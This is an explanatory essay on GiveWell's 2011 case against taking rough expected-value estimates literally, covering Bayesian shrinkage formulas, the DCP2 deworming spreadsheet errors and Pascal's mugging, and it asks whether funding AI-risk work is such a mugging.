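# GiveWell's case against literal expected-value estimates, and whether funding AI risk work is a Pascal's mugging

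## What are expected-value estimates, and what is a Pascal's mugging?

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Insurers and gamblers have long used it to compare uncertain choices, and some charity researchers now use it to compare donations. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should not take rough expected-value estimates literally, especially when an estimate rests on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. An argument for acting on such a chance is called a "Pascal's mugging". Karnofsky at first suspected that appeals for money to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence were Pascal's muggings. By 2016 he was leading Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic organization, into funding work to prevent such a catastrophe.

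### An expected value, worked out

An insecticide-treated bed net, which keeps off the mosquitoes that carry malaria, costs about $5 to buy and deliver. Saving a life with nets costs far more, and GiveWell (2021) showed why with a calculation for one distribution in Guinea. A donation of $4,500 pays for about 1,001 nets. People use about 79% of them, or 795, which cover 1,431 people at 1.8 people per net. About 12 of those people would die each year from any cause without nets, and about 11.4 would die with them. The nets protect people for 2.1 years on average, so the donation averts roughly 1.3 deaths. GiveWell then lowered the figure to 1.0 because such donations lead other funders to move some of their money elsewhere.

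That one life is an expected value, and nobody can identify the person whom the nets saved. The nets lower the risk of dying by a little under one in a thousand for each of the 1,431 people, which adds up to the 1.3 deaths averted in the unadjusted estimate. In any given village, the nets may save nobody or four people.

The estimate is calculated by multiplying several factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If people used half of the nets instead of 79%, the donation would save about a third fewer lives. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* therefore gives a range of roughly $3,000 to $8,000 per death averted in the places where GiveWell supports campaigns. Malaria nets are among the best-studied programmes a donor can choose, so most estimates in philanthropy will be less reliable than this one.

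Suppose the same $4,500 could go to a political campaign with one chance in 1,000 of winning a reform that saves 5,000 lives. The expected value is 5,000 divided by 1,000, or five lives, which is five times that of the nets. A donor who ranks options by expected value alone will pick the campaign, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 the money achieves nothing. Many people would accept that, but they should be more bothered by where the "one in 1,000" came from. The figures for nets are based on trials and surveys, while the campaign's odds may be a guess. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the campaign's expected value is half a life, which is less than that of the nets.

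### Priors and evidence

A prior is what someone believes about a quantity before seeing a new estimate of it. Bayes's rule is the formula for revising a prior given new evidence. In its simplest form, the rule is that the odds on a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

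A donor might think that one in ten programmes of some type works, which makes the prior odds 1 to 9. A trial of one such programme then gives a good result. Trials of this design give good results for 80% of the programmes that work and 20% of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so the donor should be much more hopeful than before but still expect the programme to fail.

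The same reasoning applies to amounts. Someone who has read many careful estimates of the cost of saving a life, nearly all in the thousands of dollars, has good reason to suspect a mistake when they hear of a charity that does it for $5. Good independent evidence would reduce that suspicion. GiveWell compared its assumptions about past net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with a national survey, and paid a local firm to interview households, before it made a $276 million grant for nets there, announced in August 2026. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reports that the survey showed a fall in infections close to the predicted one. GiveWell expects the grant to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

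Strong enough evidence can justify believing a claim with a very low prior. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of flipping a coin 20 times and writing down the exact sequence of heads and tails. Beforehand, that sequence had a one in 1,048,576 chance of occurring. Afterwards you readily believe it occurred, because you are over a million times more likely to see that sequence if the coin produced it than if it did not. The stranger in Yudkowsky's Pascal's mugging thought experiment offers no evidence except his word, which is too weak to overcome a tiny prior.

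### The wager and the mugging

The name "Pascal's mugging" plays on Pascal's wager, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument in his *Pensées* that a person unsure whether God exists should bet on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* identifies three separate arguments in the passage, and most of the scholarly literature concerns the third, which relies on an infinite reward. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares the wager to a lottery ticket with an infinite prize, which has infinite expected value however small the chance of winning.

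Critics object to the infinite reward in Pascal's wager. Some argue that other gods might also offer infinite rewards, and that one might even admit only atheists to heaven, so the infinite values seem to cancel out. Others hold that infinite values make no sense in decision theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*.

Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, replaced the infinite stakes with finite ones. In an October 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, he imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three, with that many layers.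 With four, the number is too large to picture, but it is still finite. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the small probability that the threat is real by 3^^^^3 lives, the expected loss far exceeds the value of anything else you might do with five dollars.

Yudkowsky's point was that a standard way of assigning priors does not make the probability of the mugger's story small enough to offset the promised payoff. The method is a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A hypothesis's prior probability halves with each additional bit (a one or a zero) needed to write it as a computer program. This penalty is sufficient for moderately large claims. In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky considers a mugger who offers to save a googol lives, which is 10<sup>100</sup>. If the full story takes more than 332 bits to specify, its prior is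 below 2<sup>−332</sup>, or about 10<sup>−100</sup>, and the offer is worth less than one life in expectation.

The mugger then raises his offer to a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. The claim takes hardly any longer to state. For its length to make it improbable enough to cancel the larger payoff, the story would have to be about a googol bits long, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. However much the victim doubts the story, the mugger can add a few more symbols and make the offer large enough to outweigh that doubt.

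The same problem affects choices that don't involve a mugger. An expected value is a sum over every hypothesis, and if some hypotheses grow in stakes faster than they shrink in probability, the terms keep growing and the sum never settles on a total. Every choice then depends on the most far-fetched scenarios anyone could write down. In 2007, Yudkowsky worried that although a person would dismiss the mugger, a machine built only to multiply probabilities by payoffs would pay. He thought nobody should pay, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he had no satisfactory account of which step in the reasoning was wrong.

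Philosophers mostly know the problem from *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of a wallet holding 10 livres. He first offers money, and Pascal allows one chance in 1,000 that the man would come back the next day with ten times the sum. When the mugger promises 2,000 times the sum instead, Pascal lowers the odds because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. At this stage Pascal's doubt grows with the size of the promise, and the mugger fails to persuade him.

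Then the mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite number of happy days. He asks how likely it is that he has this power and will keep *any* promise he makes with it, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). The mugger makes his offer only after hearing this answer. He will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) happy days in exchange for the contents of the wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected return is 10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup>, or 100 happy days, in exchange for one. Pascal complains that he has been having doubts about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal gives up the wallet.

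The swindle works because Pascal commits himself to a single probability for promises of every size before the mugger chooses the size. If Pascal had kept lowering the probability as the promise grew, as he did with the livres, the calculation might never have come out in the mugger's favour. Much of the later debate is about whether he would have been justified in doing so. Karnofsky's 2011 essay contains a formula for lowering the probability in this way, and philosophers have since argued over whether one may disregard very small probabilities altogether.

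Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to raise the problem he had in mind. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so he can do the multiplication and decline an offer of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days. The problem begins with numbers like the googolplex, which is far larger than the count of anything in the visible universe.

### How the phrase spread

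Outside philosophy, people soon used "Pascal's mugging" without reference to probability, as they had already done with "Pascal's wager". In March 2009 Yudkowsky published a post called "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy". According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, he complained that people dismiss gambles with big payoffs as Pascal's wagers, although a large payoff does not imply a small chance of getting it.

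Four years later he made the same complaint about "Pascal's mugging", a term he had coined himself. He wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that he regretted inventing it, because people were using it for "an emotional feeling of being mugged" when somebody presented them with a high-stakes charitable proposal, whether or not the proposal was supposed to have a low probability of success. He added that someone who wants to affect the fate of humanity doesn't need minute probabilities, because he expected the present century to offer middling chances of doing so.

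People kept using the term in the wider sense despite his objection. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Its entry *Pascal's mugging* calls it incorrect to apply the term merely because the stakes are high, but the posts filed under that entry show that readers readily applied it to AI. Robert Wiblin argued in a 2015 post that calling AI safety research a Pascal's mugging "isn't a strong response". The title of a 2021 interview with the journalist Tom Chivers describes him as finding AI a plausible existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential) while feeling as if he were in a Pascal's mugging.

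Yudkowsky had a stake in the question, since he had founded a charity that raised money by appealing to AI risk, but he is right about the definition. A Pascal's mugging needs both a vast payoff and a minute probability, so a one-in-ten chance of disaster would not qualify. But a sceptic can accept the definition and still argue that the chance of a donation preventing an AI catastrophe is minute, or that nobody has good grounds for saying otherwise. A mugging also doesn't need magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and bases his case on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act could alter it.

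### The organisations

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. It has since directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention alone, according to GiveWell (2026).

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had been funding AI safety work since 2015.

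Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a charity, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years it turned to the problem of making such AI safe, according to its own history. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, after it sold its annual conference to Singularity University and agreed to give up the similar name (MIRI, 2013). Karnofsky assessed it as a possible recipient of donations in 2012, under its old name, a year after he set out his general case against literal expected-value estimates.

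Was that general case sound? And if it was, does it count against funding work on AI risk?

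## What did GiveWell argue in 2011?

Karnofsky's argument grew out of a dispute about the cost-effectiveness of deworming. In *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, a March 2010 GiveWell blog post, he examined the published cost of treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a reference work on health spending that the Gates Foundation largely funded, put the cost at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), or $3.41 for each extra year of healthy life. Yet the economists who ran a well-known trial in Kenya had put treatment with the same drug at $280 per DALY, about 80 times as much. Karnofsky concluded that deworming could well be as cost-effective as vaccines, but that nobody had grounds to call it several times more so.

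Will Crouch, now known as the philosopher William MacAskill, disagreed in the comments that August. He belonged to Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give more and to choose charities carefully, which had put two deworming charities at the top of its list. Crouch accepted that the figure was rough. He argued that this was no reason to rate a programme lower unless the donor disliked risk or the errors tended to be optimistic, and he thought they tended to be pessimistic. In another exchange that year he considered Deworm the World, which spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Even if the other 26% achieved nothing, the cost would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60 per DALY, still slightly less than the most optimistic figure for treating tuberculosis. He wrote that a donor could therefore recommend the charity without finding out what the 26% did.

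Karnofsky replied with two examples. In the first, one person catches ten fish in an hour and another catches one. The first person is probably the better angler, but you wouldn't expect him to catch ten times as many fish in future. In the second, men average 69 inches in height, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3 inches, and a very unreliable measurement puts Alan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. By these measurements, half of Alan's height is greater than all of Bob's, by 50 inches to 20, but anyone who knows how tall men usually are would expect the opposite. Karnofsky thought that a charity might be in Alan's position if it wastes half its money but runs a programme that looks five times better.

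GiveWell published the full argument a year later, on 18 August 2011, in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*.

### The approach he opposed

Karnofsky criticized what he called the "explicit expected-value" (EEV) approach. Someone using it multiplies several rough figures to estimate a charity's value per dollar, V. They admit that V is very uncertain, but they consider it as likely to be too low as too high, so they treat it as the expected value. If they have doubts about the charity, they multiply V by, say, 25% and find that the result still beats the alternatives. EEV, as he defined it, treats a wild guess and a well-researched figure the same if they come to the same number. Besides Crouch, his examples included a website with rough calculations rating lobbying for foreign aid 8 to 22 times as good as giving to the health charity VillageReach,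 and people who had told GiveWell that preventing human extinction must be the best cause at "any imaginable probability of success".

Some of his objections appealed to common sense. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you also have a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. A follower of EEV would fund the research instead of saving the child. They would also choose a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

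Karnofsky also worried about what would happen if many donors thought this way. Charities would have a strong incentive to say they worked on whatever had the highest published estimate, and no incentive to publish evidence that they were achieving less. Donors would have little reason to check. He imagined people who spend heavily on trying to control the weather. If they estimate that this is worth far more than anything else, they will struggle to justify an expensive study of whether it works at all, even though they badly need one.

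This last complaint is overstated, because expected-value reasoning does give a reason to investigate. A study that might change where the money goes has an expected value of its own, often a large one. The complaint does hold against donors who treat V as settled, which is the habit Karnofsky was describing, but those donors are misapplying the theory. Karnofsky wrote that he trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics he went on to present, and that he would probably still reject EEV if the mathematics turned out to be flawed.

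### From beer ratings to a formula

Even an unbiased estimate can need correcting. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero for a given true value, but a donor knows only the estimate and has to infer the true value. Because ordinary charities are much more common than spectacular ones, many charities with spectacular estimates will be ordinary ones whose estimates happened to be too high. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

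BeerAdvocate, a site where drinkers rate beers out of five, corrected for it with a published formula:

weighted rank = (v ÷ (v + m)) × R + (m ÷ (v + m)) × C

R is the beer's average rating and v is its number of reviews. C is the average rating for all beers on the list, then 3.66, and m is a constant that the site had set at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews at the average rating. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78, one with ten scores 4.33, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. With the same values of C and m, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70, which is the order most diners would choose.

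BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for setting m at 10. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger value, and that lesser-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it. A charity evaluator has a harder job, because an estimate doesn't come with a count of reviews to show how much evidence is behind it, and nobody knows the average good that a donated dollar does. It isn't even clear which average to use, since a deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with all charities.

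Karnofsky therefore needed a version that works without review counts. He asked Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to write out the mathematics. In the model, the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate x misses the truth by an error that also follows a bell curve, centred on zero, with standard deviation s. Bayes's rule then gives a new bell curve, whose mean is

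(μ/σ² + x/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula reduces to x ÷ (1 + s²). It then adjusts an estimate of 10 as follows.

| Standard deviation of the estimate error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
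| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

A follower of EEV would be indifferent between these four charities. In the bottom row, the error is as large as the estimate, so the charity could easily be no better than average, and a donor should hardly change his mind about it. If the error in measuring Alan and Bob has a standard deviation of 30 inches, the formula gives 69.3 inches for Alan and 68.5 for Bob.

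Karnofsky criticised people who sense that their estimate is too high and multiply it by 10% or 20% to be safe. The right correction depends on how rough the estimate is, how firm the prior is and how far apart the two are, so a discount that feels cautious may be much too small. He was equally critical of people who say they have no real prior and can therefore take a rough estimate at face value. Everyone has seen the results of some of their own actions, and he thought this was enough to base a prior on.

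Karnofsky had also posted *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky objected to the example in the comments. He wrote that the prior and the evidence in the charts could not both be right. In the row with an error of 1, the adjusted value of 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, so neither gives any reason to expect it. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who got this result should notice that they were confused, instead of multiplying the curves together. Another reader replied that the charts were artificial examples, meant to show the effect quickly. That is a fair defence of the charts, but multiplying bell curves does give a compromise even when the prior and the evidence conflict sharply. When a reliable friend tells you something incredible, you decide either that he is mistaken or that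 it happened, rather than believing half of it.

Since errors in cost-effectiveness figures tend to be proportional, Karnofsky suggested applying the same formula to logarithms. If error and real differences contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, the ratio between two programmes' estimates shrinks to its square root, so a programme that looks five times better is probably about 2.2 times better. In the 2010 exchange, GiveWell had guessed that the contributions were about equal, and that a charity twice as effective as another could then outweigh a fivefold disadvantage on paper. Under this formula, the twofold advantage would nearly offset the disadvantage, which shrinks to about 2.2.

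Amodei's write-up, which used logarithms, assumed that measurement errors multiply a figure by exactly 1 on average. A reader named Guy Srinivasan noticed that an error as likely to double a figure as to halve it multiplies the figure by more than 1 on average, because doubling adds more than halving removes. He redid the sums and found that large measurement errors still made it very hard to end up with a large adjusted value. Crouch had relied on the same asymmetry in 2010. He supposed a 10% chance that deworming was 20 times worse than stated and a 1% chance that it was 20 times better, and wrote that its expected value would be twice the estimate. If the estimate is right the rest of the time, the expected value is only about a tenth higher than the estimate.

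### Why he seldom used the formula

Karnofsky then advised against doing the calculation in most real cases. It requires numbers for the prior and the error, and he doubted anyone could supply either. He believed his instinct for how much an action would achieve drew on far more experience than he could write down, so a formal prior would leave most of that experience out.

In the comments under the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky gave a more concrete explanation to David Barry, a reader who had tried the calculation anyway. Karnofsky preferred bed nets to deworming partly because records of deaths are more reliable than records of mild illness. Several trials and national campaigns had also found similar results for nets. He had a clear idea of what malaria does to a person, whereas the harm from worms seemed to be visible only through statistical analysis. Each of these differences affects how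 wrong an estimate might be, and he had trouble imagining a reasonable way to put any of them into a formula.

Barry's calculations show how much depends on the prior. He supposed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 just makes the top 5% of its kind. A typical charity of that kind then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry thought that GiveWell held something like the first view and Giving What We Can the second, and that this was their main disagreement.

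Karnofsky offered rules of thumb in place of the formula. He wanted more evidence when he was considering giving more, and he tried to judge how much of the difference between two estimates was likely to be error. He distrusted arguments whose conclusions defied common sense, unless the evidence was strong. His prior about charities was sceptical because GiveWell had usually found more unwarranted optimism the more closely it examined an estimate.

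The rule he relied on most was to look for several lines of analysis that support the same conclusion and are as independent of one another as possible. In the model, agreement between independent estimates raises the adjusted value. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 3 has an adjusted value of 1. Four such estimates, if independent, give about 3.1, and nine give 5. If all nine rely on the same data or the same assumption, they share the same error, and the adjusted value is still 1.

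An outsider can't check a hunch the way they can check a formula. Karnofsky conceded that people can use following their gut as an excuse to believe what they want, and he hoped open discussion would catch mistakes. Research on judgement doesn't clearly support him. One reader cited work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose crude scoring formulas outperformed experts' overall impressions in many fields. Another cited a study in which people who had to explain their ratings of jams agreed less with professional tasters than people who simply rated them. Karnofsky answered that a simple scoring rule is very different from an expected-value calculation full of guesses, which is true but isn't evidence that intuition does better.

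### Did he reject expected value?

Karnofsky's essay was about how to find an option's true expected value. He accepted the goal of maximising expected value, though many readers thought he was attacking it. He told them that he was risk-neutral in his own giving, meaning that he would take a gamble if its true expected value was higher than that of a safe option.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, thought this left little to argue about. He wrote the next day that the essay mixed up two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. He thought hardly anyone disputed the goal of maximizing expected value, and that the essay's real target was people who use unadjusted figures. He said his own group had informally pulled its estimates towards the average since before its launch in 2009. Someone who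 scores 150 on an IQ test should expect a lower score on the next one, and a charity with an unusually high estimate should likewise be expected to fall short of it.

Karnofsky didn't believe that they agreed. Giving What We Can appeared to rank charities in the order of DCP2's figures, and he knew of nothing it had published on how large the errors in those figures might be. Ord replied that Giving What We Can quoted the raw figures because it had no other computed ones. He also objected to the bell curves. Some health programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution can't represent, and others save nearly as much money as they cost, so their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit. Karnofsky also applied the model to Pascal's mugging, and Ord thought the distribution was the wrong one for that case.

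Ord's reading left out what Amodei considered the main point, that expected value can be the right goal and still be a poor working method. In principle you could explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, but nobody could do it, and trying wouldn't tell you much about the war. Amodei thought that writing out probabilities and payoffs is often the wrong level of abstraction in the same way. Promoting the rule of law in a country, for instance, brings benefits through small changes in what millions of people think and do, and a rough belief that stable societies are good for people is more useful than trying to add them all up. He also found the language of expected value seductive, because people tend to forget the caveats once they see numbers.

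Beckstead, another philosopher in Ord's circle, thought nearly the opposite. He wrote that after a reasonable effort to gather evidence, the best calculation you can do is "by far the most important input" into a large philanthropic decision. A commenter, Jonah S., gave probably the best reason for this view. The true values of projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, and intuition is often insensitive to such differences. A donor who relies on a general sense that two causes are both important could miss that one does a thousand times more good.

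In his reply, Amodei doubted that he would ever face a meaningful choice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that relieves poverty. He saw advanced biological weapons as an enormous future problem, but couldn't yet see what private donors could do about it. He was confident that a calculation would favour acting if donors could do something useful, though he was unsure whether they could. He said the existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

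### The error in the deworming figure

A month later, GiveWell had an example of estimate error in the figure that had started the dispute. Its staff spent months writing to six scholars before they obtained the spreadsheet behind the $3.41 estimate. They found five errors, which they reported in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. Correcting the errors raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, 96 times the published figure.

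Nearly all of the benefit in the spreadsheet came from a single symptom, cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The spreadsheet put the share of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 with this symptom at about 22%. Its source table gave the number of children at risk, only 5% of whom have the symptom, so the count was 20 times too high. The spreadsheet also used a rate per million children as the number of cases among 208,530 children, which inflated the count by another factor of about five. Correcting both errors lowers the share to 0.23%.

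The spreadsheet also overstated the severity of the impairment, giving it a weight of 0.463 on a scale where death is 1 and blindness is 0.6. The correct weight was 0.024, the same as for anaemia. Two entries in the official list of weights had been swapped, as one of the list's authors confirmed to GiveWell. Together, these mistakes exaggerated the harm from this one symptom by a factor of more than 1,800. The other two errors concerned whipworm and had much less effect.

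GiveWell became suspicious after a simple check. If 22% of the region's 110 million children in that age group had a disability that severe, they would lose 11.2 million years of healthy life annually. The official figure for all roundworm symptoms was 31,000 years among those children and 915,000 worldwide. GiveWell thought that any worm specialist who examined the calculation would have noticed the discrepancy, and inferred that none had examined it independently, although the chapter had 18 authors. DCP2 also misprinted the cost per DALY for schistosomiasis, another worm disease, as $3.36 to $6.92 instead of $336 to $692.

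GiveWell still considered deworming highly promising. It thought the corrected spreadsheet was too harsh, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY. By that estimate, the published figure was about 9 to 23 times too favourable. In a later version of the corrected estimate, which allowed for long-term effects and cheaper drugs, GiveWell found that costs varied by region, from $77 in East Asia and the Pacific to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa.

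The episode supports Karnofsky's central claim. DCP2 had ranked this treatment as the second-best buy in the volume, and the estimates at the top of a ranking are most likely to be there by mistake. But GiveWell had picked this figure partly because it looked wrong, so the case can't show how common such errors are. The errors also don't closely follow the model's bell curve, because a misread table can make one estimate wrong by a factor of 100 while those around it are roughly right.

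Beckstead lowered his confidence in DCP2 but did not give up on it. He put the chance that another highly rated estimate was free of a hundredfold calculation error at 90%, where he might earlier have said 97%. For a tenfold error, he went from 90% to 70%. Crouch praised the work and admitted that he would have thought such errors very unlikely. But he argued that if estimates are this easy to improve, donors should pay for better ones, and that a reviewer who looks only for reasons to mark a programme down will miss errors in the other direction. GiveWell's staff had themselves missed one of the five errors at first and made substantial mistakes with the long-term effects. In January 2013 GiveWell published an account by someone who had worked through its spreadsheets and found another, far less dramatic error in the DCP2 spreadsheet.

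### When a bigger claim counts for less

If donors can't rely on rough estimates, what should they do? Karnofsky gave his answer that November in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He kept the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but he now assumed that the error grows with the claim. A back-of-the-envelope estimate of X has an error of X, so there is always a 16% chance that the charity is no better than average. The adjusted value is then

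X ÷ (1 + X²)

When X is 0.5, this comes to 0.4. It peaks at 0.5 when X is 1, then falls to 0.4 when X is 2 and 0.1 when X is 10. Once X passes 1, a higher estimate makes the charity look worse. Karnofsky thought this made sense, because an absurdly low cost per life saved would have made him suspect a mistake in his calculations.

More evidence raises the peak adjusted value and moves it to larger claims. With k independent estimates, all equal to X and all equally rough, the adjusted value is kX ÷ (k + X²), which is highest when X equals the square root of k. With four estimates, the peak is 1, at a claim of 2, and with a hundred, it is 5, at a claim of 10. So while evidence is scarce, a donor gains more by finding new evidence than by finding a charity with a higher estimate.

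Karnofsky wanted evaluators to examine a charity from many angles and look for places where its story might not match reality, much as an investigative journalist would. He wasn't asking donors to commission a hundred spreadsheets, since those would share most of their data and simplifications. GiveWell already used estimated cost-effectiveness only as a threshold, and chose among the charities that passed it by the strength of the evidence.

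The decline for large claims depends heavily on how fast the error grows. Ord asked why the error should grow as fast as the claim, and suggested half of X or the square root of X. With half of X, the peak is twice as high and comes at a claim of 2, but the curve has the same shape. With the square root, the adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + X), which levels off just below 1 and never falls. If the error stays the same size, the adjusted value rises in proportion to the claim, without limit. So Bayes's rule penalises extravagant claims only if their errors are assumed to be extravagant too.

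Karnofsky defended the assumption by arguing that a rough estimate is about equally likely to be worthless whatever its size. That seems reasonable for quick calculations about unfamiliar charities, but less so for an estimate that is large for well-understood reasons. Ron Noble, a reader, pointed out that the model oddly implies that the more good a charity might do, the more harm it might do too. If the estimated value is X, the model always gives about a 2% chance that the true value is −X or worse. Karnofsky granted that the model could not be exactly right, and said he would reconsider if somebody produced a better one that led to different conclusions.

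Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, objected to the prior. On a bell curve, only one charity in tens of thousands is more than four standard deviations above the middle, and only one in hundreds of billions is more than seven. Someone who believed this could never accept, on any evidence, that smallpox vaccination did a hundred times more good than a charity at the 90th percentile. Shulman also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion about humanity's future, which nobody should be able to predict from their opinions about charities. If humanity has a long future, the few million dollars a year spent tracking dangerous asteroids did an immense amount of good. The prior all but rules out doing so much good, so anyone who accepts it must conclude that humanity is heading for extinction or stagnation.

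Karnofsky gave up the bell curve for quantities such as lives saved and proposed a log-normal prior instead. Shulman thought this reduced the problem without removing it. Karnofsky believed his conclusions would hold for any prior on which the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, but he said he hadn't proved it.

Beckstead remained unconvinced that any such adjustment could rank existential-risk work below health programmes in poor countries. He argued that the stakes are astronomical and that it would not be very surprising if our actions had some very small effect on the risk. Karnofsky replied that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for a great many past actions, few of which had worked out. He wrote that his prior was narrow enough to discount even a claim like "1% chance of saving the world".

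## Does the Bayesian adjustment defeat Pascal's mugging?

Karnofsky first used the formula X ÷ (1 + X²) in August 2011 to respond to Pascal's mugging, three months before he used it to compare charities. In the copy of GiveWell's essay that he posted on LessWrong, he called it a proposed "solution" to the mugging and said that it was new as far as he knew.

### The formula applied to the mugger

The mugger claims that paying him is worth X, measured in standard deviations of what the donor's actions usually achieve. He gives so little reason to believe this that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky set the error to X as well. The normal model adjusts an estimate x with error s to x ÷ (1 + s²), so the mugger's claim becomes X ÷ (1 + X²), which is just under 1/X when X is large.

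GiveWell's essay contrasts this with a donor who thinks he is being careful. He assigns a 99.99% chance to the claim being worthless, so he values the offer at 0.0001X.

| Claimed value | After a flat 99.99% discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The flat discount reduces small claims more than Karnofsky's adjustment does, but the mugger can always overcome it by naming a bigger number. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, a bigger number makes the mugger's offer worse. Karnofsky thought this agreed with common sense. If someone demands $10 and threatens to harm one person, you should take him more seriously than if he threatens to harm 100, and far more seriously than if he threatens to harm 3^^^3.

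The mugger's speech barely changes the donor's uncertainty either, so in this model the donor's beliefs are almost the same as before the speech. The variance of the adjusted distribution is X² ÷ (1 + X²), which is 0.999999 after a claim of 1,000, compared with 1 before it.

### Thin tails and cheap claims

A bell curve has extremely thin tails, so values far from the middle get almost no probability. Its height at ten standard deviations is e<sup>−50</sup> times its peak height, or about 10<sup>−22</sup>, and at 1,000 standard deviations it is about 10<sup>−217,147</sup> times the peak. A donor with this prior has almost ruled out a benefit of that size before anyone claims one.

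The donor also gets almost no evidence for the claim. When the error is as large as the claim, a claim of X is only about 1.65 times (the square root of e) as likely if the true value is X as if it is 0, however large X is. At a claim of 10, the donor therefore weighs evidence of 1.65 to 1 against prior odds of about 10<sup>22</sup> to 1, so the assumptions nearly determine the conclusion.

Assuming such weak evidence seems right for a mugger. He can say "a googolplex" as easily as "a thousand", so the size of the number adds nothing to his credibility. The thin tail is harder to defend. Karnofsky himself came to prefer a log-normal prior for quantities such as lives saved, a change that makes a large difference.

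Suppose the natural logarithm of an action's value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The typical action is then worth 1, and about 95% of actions are worth between 1/7 and 7. If the logarithm of the estimate has an error of s, the same averaging formula gives an adjusted logarithm of ln X ÷ (1 + s²), so the adjusted median is

X<sup>1/(1 + s²)</sup>

When s is 1, estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.7, and a claimed million shrinks to a median of 1,000. When s is 2, the typical factor is 7.4, and the median is about 16. The expected values are somewhat higher, at 1,284 and about 24, because high outcomes raise an average more than low ones reduce it. These discounts are severe, but the adjusted value has no ceiling. With s at 2, a mugger can still reach a median of 1,000 by claiming 10<sup>15</sup>.

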